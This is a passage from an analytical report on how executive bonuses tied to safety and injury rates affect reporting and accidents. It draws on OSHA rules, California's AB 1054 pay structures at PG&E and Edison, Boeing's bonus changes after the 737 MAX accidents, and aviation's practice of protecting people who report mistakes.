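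Executive bonuses probably have a weaker direct effect on injury records than bonuses for lower-level staff. A chief executive doesn't fill in the injury log or take injured workers to the clinic, and would need other people's help to falsify a company-wide rate. But executives decide what their subordinates are paid for and how much the company spends on checking its records. An executive whose bonus depends on a low injury rate has a reason to offer subordinates prizes for low rates, and little reason to look for unrecorded injuries.

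One GAO finding suggests that pressure from above can spread in this way. Customers may ask contract manufacturers for their injury rates before signing. Of the manufacturers whose customers asked, 38% had prizes for low injury rates, compared with 13% of the others. This is what one would expect if companies that need a low rate reward their workers for reporting one. But the comparison doesn't prove that the customers' questions led to the prizes, because larger manufacturers may be more likely both to be asked and to offer prizes.

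### US rules on incentive schemes

In June 2011 OSHA barred employers from rewarding workers for low injury rates, but at first only if they took part in its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. Officials in one region estimated that almost 20% of their participants were breaking the new policy. OSHA extended the ban in 2013 to a similar programme for small employers, and in 2015 it added a description of incentive schemes to its inspectors' manual, as GAO records.

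In May 2016 OSHA issued a rule that bars all employers required to keep injury records from retaliating against workers for reporting injuries. Their reporting procedures also must not discourage a reasonable employee from reporting. OSHA said that withholding a prize because someone had reported an injury could count as retaliation. The rule also allowed OSHA to act without waiting for the worker to complain.

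OSHA reinterpreted the rule in October 2018, under the Trump administration, without changing its text. In a memorandum to its regional offices, the agency said prizes for low injury rates were acceptable as long as employers did not use them in a way that discouraged reporting. An employer could withhold a prize after a reported injury if it had taken adequate precautions against discouraging reports. Examples of such precautions were rewards for identifying hazards, training on the right to report, and a way of checking whether workers felt free to report. The Biden administration left this interpretation in place.

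The rule protects the employee who reports an injury. It doesn't stop a board from paying a chief executive a bonus for a low injury rate, because the executive who loses that bonus is not the person who reported the injury.

### Paying people to report hazards

OSHA has long preferred rewards for taking part in safety work. In 2012 its suggestions included T-shirts for members of safety committees, modest rewards for ideas that improve safety, and a party when everyone has completed training, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). The argument for such rewards is that a worker who earns money by reporting a loose guardrail has a reason to give the company information it needs.

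Peters and Kosmoski make the same case for mines. They suggest rewarding miners for checking methane levels, posting warning signs where the roof has no support, and reporting near misses. Managers can observe these actions every week, whereas injuries are rare enough that a period without one may only mean good luck. They recommend smaller bonuses tied to precautions rather than simply abolishing existing bonuses, which make up a large part of pay at some mines.

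There is little evidence that rewarding safe behaviour works. GAO found six studies of incentive programmes, but only one, by Hinze in 2002, separately measured how rewards for behaviour and rewards for low injury rates affected injury rates. Rewards for behaviour were associated with lower injury rates, while rewards for low rates made no difference. This result supports behaviour rewards, especially since one might expect prizes for low rates to reduce recorded injuries through underreporting alone. But another study found that behaviour rewards had no effect on the reporting of injuries and near misses, and a third, which looked at safe practices, was inconclusive. GAO judged that all six studies had limitations that prevented general conclusions.

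Workers can also game rewards for reporting by submitting trivial reports to meet a quota, as they did with Transocean's observation cards. This is usually less harmful than hiding injuries, because a manager can discard a trivial report but can't investigate an injury that nobody reported. The larger risk is that managers miss an important report among the trivial ones. An employer can reduce this risk by paying for reports of hazards that an inspector confirms and someone repairs, instead of for every report.

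The effect of such rewards also depends on how managers respond to bad news. When PG&E stopped counting late tickets in the bonus, the email to supervisors described them as "a sign that your area might need help". This sensible approach might have worked if the company had then sent help. Instead, the next director treated every late ticket as a failure, and employees went back to hiding them.

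## California's law on the pay of electric utility executives

Southern California Edison and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), whose employees falsified injury and pipe-marking records, now need California's approval for how they pay their executives. Few governments review executive pay this way. California began after power lines started several deadly wildfires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and pushed PG&E into bankruptcy. A 2019 law, AB 1054, protects utilities from much of the cost of such fires and sets safety conditions, including one on executive pay. Governor Gavin Newsom said the pay rules would keep utilities accountable, according to Petersen's *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire*.

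### What the law asks for

Utilities apply each year for a certificate from the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a state agency known as Energy Safety. To get one, a utility needs an approved wildfire plan, a safety committee on its board and an approved pay structure, among other things. The law, as published by FindLaw, requires the pay structure to "promote safety as a priority" and use measurable, enforceable targets. Most of an executive's pay must depend on objective results. A significant part must depend on the company's long-term performance, and the company must hold that part back for at least three years.

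The law also allows, but does not require, two much tougher designs. A utility can tie "100 percent of incentive compensation to safety performance". It can also deny all incentive pay if it causes "a catastrophic wildfire that results in one or more fatalities". PG&E and Edison have adopted neither. The law sets no minimum weight for safety, and Energy Safety must approve any structure that meets the general principles.

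The regulator sometimes rejects a utility's pay structure. Energy Safety's *Executive Compensation* page shows that the state rejected the structure of Bear Valley Electric Service, a small utility, in April 2021 and approved a revised one that August. PG&E revised its submission twice in 2022 and twice in 2023 before winning approval. Decisions can also come very late. PG&E received approval for its 2025 bonus design in December 2025, after executives had worked under it for most of the year. Energy Safety (2025) approved the structures of Edison and two smaller utilities at the same time.

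### What a certificate is worth

After a utility's equipment starts a fire, the company can ask the CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, to let it recover what it paid in claims. Energy Safety explains that the commission presumes a utility with a certificate acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. A utility without one has to show that it acted reasonably. The certificate therefore affects who finally bears the cost of the claims, though it does not shield the company from liability to victims.

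AB 1054 created a $21 billion state wildfire fund, and Edison has told shareholders it expects the fund to cover most or all of its payments for the Eaton fire of January 2025. A utility therefore has a strong reason to submit a pay plan that the regulator will accept.

However, a regulator may hesitate to refuse a certificate over a weak bonus target, because refusal could expose the utility to billions of dollars in costs. An existing certificate also stays valid until the agency decides on the next application, so a slow review does not penalize the utility.

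### PG&E's scorecard for 2025

PG&E's *2026 Joint Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the full calculation of the annual bonus for 2025, in which safety had a 60% weight. Reaching the target on a measure earned points equal to its weight, and reaching the maximum earned twice as many.

| Measure | Weight | Target | Maximum | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires started by PG&E equipment in high-risk areas and weather, per 100,000 circuit miles | 25% | 1.16 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 27.5 |
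| Quality of line inspections and tree work (index) | 10% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.977 | 19.8 |
| Digging damage to gas lines, per 1,000 marking requests | 5% | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 10.0 |
| Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, safety and reliability score | 5% | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Availability of dam outlets | 5% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 10.0 |
| Serious injuries | 10% | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Customers with five or more power cuts | 5% | 506,497 | 490,992 | 420,005 | 10.0 |
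| Customer satisfaction score | 5% | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Core earnings per share | 20% | $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 40.0 |
| Operating cash flow | 10% | $9.3 billion | $10.7 billion | $8.7 billion | 7.9 |
| Total | 100% | | | | 139.0 |

Patricia Poppe, chief executive of PG&E's parent company, had a target bonus of $2.1 million and received 139% of it, or $2.9 million. (PG&E says the law covers only the utility's own executives, but that it has influenced pay at the parent too.)

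The injury measure has an important advantage over the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) because it counts only life-threatening and life-altering injuries, which are much harder to hide than a sprained wrist. It also includes contractors. PG&E says it considered the danger that focusing too much on reported injuries would discourage workers from getting treatment.

The number of serious injuries, four, met the target, but the plan sets the score to zero after certain deaths, and a contractor and a member of the public had died. This cost Poppe 10 points, or $210,000, about 1.4% of her target pay of $15.4 million. Raising core earnings from $1.48 to $1.50 a share was worth 20 points. Based on PG&E's figures, the company had about 2.2 billion shares, so that increase amounted to roughly $44 million of extra profit and earned her twice as much as the two deaths cost her. Core earnings leave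 out some costs of past fires, including settlements with regulators, so those costs do not reduce the bonus.

Similarly, the fire measure's score falls to zero if PG&E's equipment starts a fire that kills someone or damages more than 500 buildings. This addresses a weakness of Transocean's and BP's formulas, in which a disaster could count as little more than one additional incident. But if such a fire had occurred in 2025, Poppe would have lost 27.5 points and still received 111.5% of her target bonus, unless the pay committee had used its power to reduce any score to zero.

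PG&E also ties long-term awards to safety, which is unusual. Poppe's long-term award for 2025 was $11.9 million, and 70% of it consists of shares that depend on performance over three years. Two safety measures make up 40% of the weighting for those shares: how effectively PG&E strengthens its lines against fire, and how much repair work it completes in high-risk areas. Altogether, about $4.6 million, or 30% of her target pay, depended on safety, compared with 3% in the invented package from the first section.

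PG&E attributes this design partly to AB 1054 and partly to commitments it made when the CPUC approved its plan to leave bankruptcy. A deadly fire does not automatically reduce the long-term awards, although the committee may cut them to zero.

### Edison's bonuses after the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire began on 7 January 2025 in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings. Edison International's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) says it is "likely" that the utility's equipment "could have been associated with the ignition". A leading theory is that a transmission line the company had not used for 50 years briefly became live. Edison denies negligence, and state investigators had not published a cause by March 2026.

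The fire did not lower the bonus formula's result. The parent company's scorecard came to 140% of target and the utility's to 143%. Edison's plan allowed a deduction for serious injuries to the public caused by a system failure, but the committee recorded "no qualifying events", perhaps because the investigation was unfinished.

Executives even earned the maximum for preventing fires. Edison had 29 reportable ignitions in high-risk areas, against a target of 37. If the committee scored the measure proportionately, one more ignition would have cost Pedro Pizarro, chief executive of Edison's parent company, about $14,000. Each ignition counts the same, whether the fire destroys a town or burns a patch of grass.

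The committee then used its discretion to cut three executives' bonuses by about 40%. Pizarro's fell by $1.07 million to $1.6 million, which was 84% of his target. Steven Powell, who ran the utility, lost $442,000, and Jill Anderson, its chief operating officer, lost $244,000. Some other executives at the utility lost about 20% of theirs. Maria Rigatti, the parent company's finance chief, kept her full $1.2 million bonus.

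Edison said the cuts were "not a reflection of the performance" of the company or the three executives. Like BP's unexplained cut after Texas City, these cuts gave executives little idea of what they should have done differently.

Petersen reported that Pizarro's total pay still rose by 20%, to $16.6 million, and Powell's by more than 65%, to $6.5 million. Edison's long-term awards depend on its earnings, its share price and whether executives stay. Energy Safety approved the pay structure even though none of these awards has a safety measure.

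Edison's main defence is that executives lost money on their shares. The awards that Pizarro, Powell, Anderson and Rigatti held before the fire had lost nearly 40% of their value by February 2026. That loss was probably larger than the bonus cuts, as it was for Transocean's chief executive. But the loss was shrinking. The share price fell from about $80 to $50 within a month of the fire and had recovered to about $73 by March 2026.

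Edison's profit rose from $1.3 billion to $4.5 billion, partly because AB 1054 protected the company from the cost of the fire. The law was supposed to give executives a reason to prevent fires, but by protecting shareholders it weakened the largest financial penalty executives faced.

This was only the second time Edison had cut executives' pay because of a wildfire, according to Pasadena Now. The first cut was harsher and came before AB 1054 existed. Some executives lost their entire bonus after the Woolsey fire of November 2018.

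### Objections from consumer advocates, and the replies

The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a San Francisco consumer group, has repeatedly asked regulators to reject Edison's pay plans. TURN's director, Mark Toney, called the law's accountability measures "toothless" after Edison's 2024 results. Edison's equipment started 178 fires that year, up from 90 the year before, serious injuries to employees were 56% above average, and five contractors died. Cash bonuses still rose for four of the top five executives, by as much as 17%.

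Petersen (2025) reported in *Edison customers are paying more for fire prevention* that Edison answered that the number of fires varies from year to year. That is true, but the defence would be stronger if bonuses had varied too. Edison's goals for 2025 also included avoiding employee deaths but did not mention contractors, although all five workers who died in 2024 were contractors.

TURN also objects that Edison's committee has "undue discretion" to set goals and decide whether executives have met them. According to Edison's notes, the committee generally scores each goal by judgment, which partly supports the objection. One goal was to notify customers when the company shut off their power to prevent fires. In January 2025, the month of the Eaton fire, Edison notified 95% of affected customers after a shutoff had begun, while the minimum for the year was 96%. The committee gave the goal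 its full target score, presumably because the figure was 100% for the other eleven months.

Some of PG&E's long-term targets look easy. For the three years to 2025, executives earned the maximum payout on the repair measure if PG&E reached 85%, and it reached 90.4%. PG&E also beat the levels required for the maximum payout on strengthening lines and on the average length of power cuts. As a result, the awards paid 130% of target even though PG&E's shareholders did worse than those of almost every comparable utility.

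PG&E has since raised both safety targets, but the new repair target of 88% is still below what it has already achieved. It loosened the target for power cuts. Executives can now earn the maximum award if customers lose power for an average of 244 minutes, although the last result was 224. PG&E may expect more cuts for safety reasons or planned work, and it says the committee considers past results, future work and industry benchmarks. Even so, it is hard to justify a maximum award for worse service.

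Another objection is that many measures count work done instead of fires prevented. On the Edison parent company's scorecard, public safety and wildfire goals were worth 30 points at target, and only 6 of those points depended on the number of fires. The rest depended on miles of insulated or buried wire, inspections, tree trimming and notices to customers. PG&E replies that most of its measures concern outcomes, which the CPUC prefers. This is a fair description of its annual bonus, but both safety measures in its long-term awards measure work done.

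There is a good case for basing pay on completed safety work. The number of fires depends heavily on wind and drought, while insulated wire lowers the risk every year, and a regulator can check whether the company installed it. But it is hard to choose the right work to measure. None of Edison's measures covered the removal of unused lines, and victims' lawsuits claim that Edison should have removed the one in Eaton Canyon. Edison had also fallen behind on maintenance that it had told regulators its old transmission lines needed. The board would have learned more from a measure of overdue work on those lines than it did from the miles of new wire installed.

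Energy Safety responds to complaints about high pay by saying that it does not set or approve salaries. This is legally correct, but it means the amount of the payout is left almost entirely to the company.

### Comparing payouts with fires and deaths

| Company and year | Fires and deaths | Bonus formula | What executives received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, 2024 | 178 fires; five contractors died | – | Higher bonuses for four of the top five |
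| Edison, 2025 | Eaton fire, with 19 deaths | 140% of target | 84% for the chief executive |
| PG&E, 2025 | No major fire; a contractor and a member of the public died | 139% of target | 139% for the chief executive |

The two parent-company formulas gave almost the same score to a year without a major fire and to the year of the Eaton fire. This is strong evidence that Edison's formula could not detect the kind of disaster the law was meant to prevent. The two chief executives' bonuses differed only because the committee used its discretion.

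The comparison is much weaker evidence on whether AB 1054 prevents fires. PG&E reports four consecutive years without a major fire, but it has also buried more than 1,200 miles of power lines in the areas with the highest fire risk and installed hundreds of cameras. Wind and rainfall also differ between its territory and Edison's. Edison's count of 29 ignitions in 2025 does not show an improvement on 178 fires in 2024, because the 2025 count covers only high-risk areas. Since the law applies to both companies, a fairer test would compare them with utilities in other dry western states that have no such law.

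The law may have had more effect on the design of bonuses. At Edison, the weight given to safety and related goals rose from 10% in 2018 to 55% at the utility in 2022. Some of that increase was probably a response to the 2018 fires rather than the law, since the weight had already reached 30% in 2019, the year the law passed. For 2026, Edison raised the weight to 60% at the utility but left it at 50% at the parent, whose scorecard determines Pizarro's bonus.

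### Attempts to change the law

California's SB 254 amended the certificate rules in 2025 but left the two toughest pay designs optional. The law also directs the CPUC to create executive pay incentives by 2027 for connecting customers to the grid, according to the National Law Review. Utilities may therefore soon have to reward executives for fast connections as well as safety. In May 2026 Energy Safety published draft guidelines for pay structures and asked for comments.

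Legislators came close to passing a stricter rule that August. The governor and legislative leaders agreed on a bill, SB 492, that would have limited executives' pay after a deadly fire. ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill holding utilities responsible for CA wildfires advances* (2026) quoted the argument that chief executives should "feel the pain" if their companies' equipment causes a fire. The deal collapsed at the end of the session. *California lawmakers stall Newsom's wildfire liability bill* (Austin, 2026) reported that lawmakers thought the bill did too little for victims. Assembly committees resumed hearings on the cost of wildfires in the autumn.

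Making the law's optional penalty mandatory would put far more money at risk. Pizarro's pay cut was about 6% of what he would otherwise have earned, while incentive pay made up about 89% of his target pay for 2025. A penalty that large would give executives a strong reason to replace dangerous equipment, but also to shut off power more often than customers would want and to dispute the cause of any fire.

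The timing would be a problem too. Edison's committee set the 2025 bonuses in February 2026, before the state had published a cause for the Eaton fire. The company could suspend the bonuses, as Vale did, but the law requires a delay only for long-term pay. PG&E's policies for reclaiming executives' incentive pay would not solve this problem, because they cover restated accounts, miscalculated payments and personal misconduct, but not a deadly fire in itself.

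## Boeing and the airlines

Boeing, the US aircraft maker, rewrote its bonus plan after accidents, whereas California's utilities rewrote theirs because a law required it. Boeing has since partly reversed the change. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of another MAX in flight, on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, but everyone on board survived.

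### A bonus without a safety measure

Boeing's *2019 Proxy Statement* (2019) explains the bonus for 2018, the year of the first crash. The board multiplied each executive's target bonus by a company score and an individual score. Free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) determined half of the company score, and earnings per share and revenue determined a quarter each. No part of it measured safety. Boeing beat all three targets and scored 166%. For chief executive Dennis Muilenburg, the calculation was

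$2,975,000 × 166% × 110% = $5.4 million

The 110% was his individual score. The board justified it by citing record cash flow and deliveries, an acquisition and new orders, and did not mention the crash. His total reported pay was $23.4 million.

Boeing would reply that the financial measures already covered quality, since it listed "first-time quality" among the things that drive revenue and earnings. In the next year's proxy statement, Boeing expanded that item to "first-time quality and safety" but did not change the measures.

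This argument has some merit. Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, Boeing could not deliver it, and free cash flow for 2019 was minus $4.3 billion against a target of $15 billion, so the bonus formula paid nothing. But that happened only after two crashes and a worldwide grounding. For 2018, when there had been one crash, the formula paid well above target.

### What Muilenburg lost and kept

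Muilenburg left in December 2019. He lost his 2019 bonus, which had a target of $3.06 million, and received no severance pay. The part of his 2017–2019 long-term award that depended on financial results also paid nothing.

According to Boeing's 2020 proxy statement, Dennis Muilenburg kept part of his other unfinished long-term awards, in proportion to the months he had worked, and some share units he had earned before he became chief executive. One type of award for 2017 to 2019 paid 175% of target because Boeing's shares had outperformed those of nearly all its peers over the three years. In all, he left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits, and he forfeited shares worth about $14.6 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the payout corruption.

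He also kept his bonus for 2018. Boeing's clawback policy covered fraud, bribery and similar illegal acts, as well as misconduct that led to restated accounts. In 2020 the board extended it to rule violations that compromise product safety and could cause serious harm, whether an executive commits them or negligently supervises someone who does. The extended policy is broader than those of Massey and PG&E, which did not cover safety failures.

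A clawback may hurt less if the executive's next employer makes up the loss. In 2025 Boeing paid its new finance chief, Jesus Malave, $7 million to offset shares his previous employer had taken back. Boeing does not link that clawback to safety, but a company could do the same for an executive who had lost pay over an accident.

### The first changes, from 2020 to 2023

Muilenburg's successor, David Calhoun, had sat on the committee that approved the 2018 bonuses. When he took over in January 2020, the board gave him an award worth about $7 million that depended on seven goals, including the MAX's "safe return to service". Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Tammy Baldwin, asked Boeing to cancel it. They argued that the award gave Calhoun a reason to press regulators to clear the aircraft quickly.

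The objection was fair in principle, since regulatory clearance was part of the goal, but he had little to gain from haste. US regulators cleared the MAX in November 2020, and the award could not pay out before 2022. He never received it because it also required the 777X, a new long-range airliner, to enter service by the end of 2023, and Boeing missed that deadline.

Boeing also began to consult a new board committee on aerospace safety when it scored individual executives. It added safety to the company score only in 2021, with measures of product safety (the safety of the aircraft for the people who fly in them), employee safety and quality. In 2022 it added climate and diversity goals to this operational part of the bonus, which had a 25% weight by 2023.

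Boeing's *2024 Investor Update* (2024) gives the results for 2023, the year in which it built the aircraft that lost its door panel:

| Division | Points from operational results (25 at target) | Points from financial results (75 at target) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Airplanes | 33 | 39 | 72 |
| Defence and space | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Services | 34 | 85 | 119 |

Commercial Airplanes performed poorly on its financial measures but earned 132% of target on the part that included safety and quality. Five days after the year ended, the panel blew out. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the four bolts that should have secured it were missing. Factory workers had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal.

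The three operational scores were so close because Boeing measured most of the goals across the whole company. It measured only one, how steadily each division delivered its products, separately for each division. A serious quality problem in one factory could therefore have little effect on the scores.

### After the door panel

Calhoun told the board he did not want a bonus for 2023, which would have been $2.8 million (Fortune, 2024). The other top executives received payouts of up to 137% of target.

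The board also cut executives' 2024 share awards by 22%, the amount by which Boeing's share price had fallen between the accident and the day it granted the awards. Calhoun's award fell from $17 million to $13.25 million. Boeing said the aim was to hold its leaders accountable, but the cut only offset the fall in the share price, so executives received about as many shares as they would have before the accident. If the price had fallen from $100 to $78, for example, $17 million would have bought 170,000 shares before the accident, and $13.25 million would have bought about the same number after it. Without the cut, Calhoun would have received about 218,000 shares, giving him a windfall if the price recovered.

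The changes to the bonus formula were more substantial. For 2024, safety and quality goals made up 60% of the Commercial Airplanes score, and the climate and diversity goals disappeared. Dunshee lists the measures, quoting Boeing's proxy statement, in *How Boeing’s Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (2024):

- less rework, meaning repairs to things built wrongly the first time
- less "traveled work", meaning jobs left unfinished when an aircraft moves to the next stage of assembly
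- completed repairs to joints on the 787
- delivery of MAX aircraft built before 2023
- a lower employee injury rate

Reducing traveled work, meaning jobs done out of order, was a sensible safety goal because such jobs are easier to lose track of, as happened with the door panel. Delivering old stock is harder to count as a safety goal, since Boeing also wanted the cash.

The other two divisions kept a 25% weight. Executives who worked for the whole company, such as the chief executive, received the average of the three divisions' scores, so the weight for them was

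(60% + 25% + 25%) ÷ 3 = 37%

Boeing also attached a new safety condition to the performance shares in its long-term awards. It would cut the shares by a quarter if it completed two safety tasks a year late, and cancel them if it took longer. Performance shares made up 55% of Calhoun's award, or about $7.3 million. One task was to set limits in several aircraft programmes beyond which production could not continue without a safety assessment. The other was to survey employees about how well the safety management system had taken hold. Boeing only had to design and carry out the survey, so executives would still be paid even if the results were very poor.

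At a Senate subcommittee hearing in June 2024, Senator Josh Hawley asked Calhoun about his reported 2023 pay of $32.8 million and accused him of cutting corners for profit. That spring, Mike Whitaker, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had said that Boeing had prioritized production rather than safety and quality. Unlike California's Energy Safety, the FAA has no power to approve executive pay.

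### The results for 2024 and the retreat in 2025

According to Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025), Commercial Airplanes and the defence division both scored 0% under the 2024 bonus plan and services scored 56%, for an average of 19%. Calhoun, who had left in August, received no bonus, and the average payout to the top executives was 14% of target.

The new safety weight may not explain the zero score, because the defence division also scored zero and safety and quality counted for only 25% there. A long strike and low production had damaged Boeing's finances. Still, a total of zero implies that the safety and quality part also earned nothing, either because the divisions missed their goals or because the pay committee cut the score. Boeing's summary for investors gives only the totals, so it doesn't show which.

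Under a new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, Boeing replaced the three scores with a single company-wide score for 2025. Financial results made up 80% of it, and the other 20% covered both safety and "execution", such as reaching milestones in aircraft development.

| Bonus year | Weight of safety and operational goals for Commercial Airplanes | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 166% |
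| 2019 | None | 0% |
| 2023 | 25%, including climate and diversity | 72% |
| 2024 | 60%, all on safety and quality | 0% |
| 2025 | 20%, shared with execution | 131% |

Stephanie Pope, who runs Commercial Airplanes, had a target bonus of $2.0 million for 2025. Under the 2024 weights, $1.2 million of that would have depended on safety and quality. Under the 2025 plan, about $400,000 depended on safety and execution together.

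Ortberg received $3.9 million, or 131% of his $3 million target, according to Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The 20% tied to safety and execution could contribute at most 40 percentage points, so he would have received at least 91% of target even if the committee had scored that part at zero. At target, that part was worth $600,000, or 2.7% of his $22 million package. Boeing also dropped the safety condition from new long-term awards. The 2025 awards were options and shares that depended on the share price and on staying at the company, and the performance shares it brought back for 2026 depend on financial targets and shareholder returns.

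Boeing based bonuses for more than 100,000 employees on a single score because it believed a company trying to restore trust needed everyone to work towards the same goals. It could still have given safety a 60% weight in that score.

A better defence is that executives eventually lost pay over the door panel through the financial measures. Performance shares granted in 2023 paid nothing, mainly because of the production slowdown after the accident, the strike and losses on defence contracts. The committee made no adjustment to spare them. An aircraft maker with a visible safety problem can't deliver aircraft, so cash flow is a crude, delayed measure of safety. At Edison, by contrast, state law protected profits from much of the cost of a fire.

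Shareholders have mostly supported Boeing's executive pay. In April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash, 92% backed the pay report. Support was 85% in 2025 and about 90% in 2026. Boeing's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 484 million shares voted in favour and 56 million against in the 2026 vote. Boeing's directors say investors have encouraged them to keep linking pay to safety. In 2023, investors also complained that the board had too much discretion over scores. The 2025 safety score relies heavily on discretion, since the committee gave the individual goals no fixed weights and judged them as a whole.

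### The six production indicators

Most of the safety goals for 2025 came from a set of indicators that Boeing developed with the FAA after the door panel accident. These indicators also help determine whether Boeing may build aircraft faster. The last column of the table lists ways each number could improve without aircraft becoming safer. Nobody has reported any of these happening at Boeing.

| Indicator | What it measures | How it could mislead |
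|---|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of workers judged competent in core skills | Supervisors approve people too readily |
| "Notice of escape" rework | Hours spent fixing defects in parts that arrived from suppliers or Boeing's own parts plants | Workers log the hours as ordinary assembly |
| Supplier shortages | Parts missing when the assembly line needs them | Boeing accepts doubtful parts to avoid a gap |
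| Rework hours per aircraft | Time spent on repairs in final assembly | Workers leave small defects alone |
| Travelers at rollout | Jobs unfinished when the aircraft leaves the factory | Managers mark jobs as finished early |
| Ticketing performance | Quality faults recorded before delivery | Inspectors write fewer tickets |

Boeing reports that it cut rework across its airliner programmes by 60% in 2025, while deliveries rose by 72%. That could be a large improvement, or it could mean that people were finding a smaller share of the defects. A low rework figure would help Boeing's managers earn bonuses and get permission to build more aircraft. The regulator that grants this permission has its own inspectors in the factories and can compare Boeing's figures with what they see, a safeguard that most of the injury rates in earlier sections lacked.

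### Why aviation protects people who report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for breaking a rule if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident. Many US airlines also run their own programmes. A committee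 from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report and decides what to correct.

These programmes protect reporters from punishment because the crew are often the only people who know that something went wrong. If a pilot descends too early and recovers, there may be no damage, no injury and no witness outside the cockpit. The programmes do not pay for reports, which avoids the trivial submissions that quotas produced on the Deepwater Horizon.

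A bonus for fewer reported incidents would work against all this. If an airline received 200 reports of runway mistakes last year and its executives earn a bonus for cutting that number by 10%, they could earn it through better training, or because 20 crews didn't report their mistakes. Executives could discourage reports without threatening anyone, by letting the reporting form get longer or by no longer replying to people who use it. Underreporting was common at Edison and in the mines, even though injuries are harder to hide than mistakes that hurt no one.

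The number of reports can also rise because a company is becoming safer. Submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's confidential channel for employees' concerns, increased more than sixfold in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier, according to the company's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). Boeing had just urged staff to use the channel. A bonus formula that counted reports as failures would have penalized executives for the increase, but counting them as successes would have rewarded executives for an alarming start to the year.

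A safety bonus can avoid the conflict if it uses facts that nobody has to volunteer, such as accidents, damage to aircraft or regulators' findings. EasyJet, a British low-cost airline, adopted a simple version in the 2010s. It based executives' bonuses on profit and operating measures such as punctuality and customer satisfaction, and the pay committee could reduce them after a safety event it considered serious enough. Nobody at easyJet could earn more by reporting fewer safety problems, but safety affected pay only after something had gone badly wrong, and only if the committee chose to act.

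A company could also reward executives for how it responds to reports, for instance the share it investigates within 30 days and the share of confirmed hazards it fixes. More reports would then mean more work for executives, without automatically reducing their pay.

### Measuring precautions, and box-ticking

The MAX shows why a board might tie pay to precautions instead of results. It entered service in 2017 with its software flaw and had no fatal crash that year, so a board that counted crashes would have given it a perfect safety score. Unfinished jobs and rework hours, however, change every week, and managers can reduce them.

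Boeing's production indicators are better suited to the most recent accident than to the deadliest ones. They would not have caught the flaw that killed 346 people in two crashes. The software worked as its designers intended, so both aircraft would have been unsafe even if the factory had assembled them perfectly. To cover design flaws, Boeing would need to measure its design work, for example by having outside engineers re-examine a sample of safety assessments and count the serious errors they find.

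Some precautions are also much too easy to satisfy. In 2023, Boeing executives could meet the safety condition on their long-term awards by completing training in the company's safety management system. Calhoun's award that year was worth $21.25 million, which made this one of the largest safety conditions by value in any of these cases.

Even a demanding check can miss unrecorded work if it starts from the company's own paperwork. After the door panel accident, Boeing introduced random audits of documented removals, in which inspectors look at parts that workers have recorded taking off an aircraft. The removal that led to the accident was not documented. To catch it, an inspector would have had to open up the aircraft and look for the bolts.

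## What studies of many companies find

BP, Boeing and the California utilities made many other changes when they changed their executives' bonuses, so their histories can't show how much a safety bonus contributes to safety. Comparing many companies with and without such bonuses might show this, but few researchers have tried it for executives. The most direct study found fewer injuries at companies that tie executives' pay to safety, though recorded injuries can fall without anyone being safer. The evidence is stronger that the usual measure, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), varies so much by chance at most companies that a yearly bonus based on it largely rewards luck.

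### How common safety bonuses are

Pay consultants read companies' proxy statements and count the measures in their bonus plans, but they rarely count safety by itself. They usually group it with other environmental, social and governance (ESG) measures, such as carbon emissions and staff diversity, or with all non-financial measures. *ESG Incentive Practices at S&P 500 Companies* (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2024) found that 73% of these companies used at least one ESG measure, but only 22% used a measure of employee health and safety, up from 21% in 2023. Diversity, carbon emissions and employee engagement were all more common.

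More recent counts and counts by industry cover only the broader categories. The table adds figures from the *2025 Corporate Governance & Incentive Design Survey* (Meridian Compensation Partners, 2025), *The Materials & Industrials Sector* (Laddin, Peek and Tan, 2025), and a study by the consultancy WTW summarised in 401(k) Specialist's *Businesses Integrate ESG Metrics, Avoid DEI in Incentive Plans*. The industry figures come from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*.

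| Companies | What the count covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 2024 | Employee health and safety | 22% |
| S&P 500, 2025 | Any ESG measure | 76% |
| 200 large US companies, 2025 | Any non-financial measure in the annual bonus | 80% |
| 48 large materials and industrial companies, 2024 | Non-financial operating measure in the annual bonus | 48% |
| Utilities | Any ESG measure | Almost 90% |
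| Energy, real estate and materials | Any ESG measure | About two-thirds |
| Information technology | Any ESG measure | Under a third |

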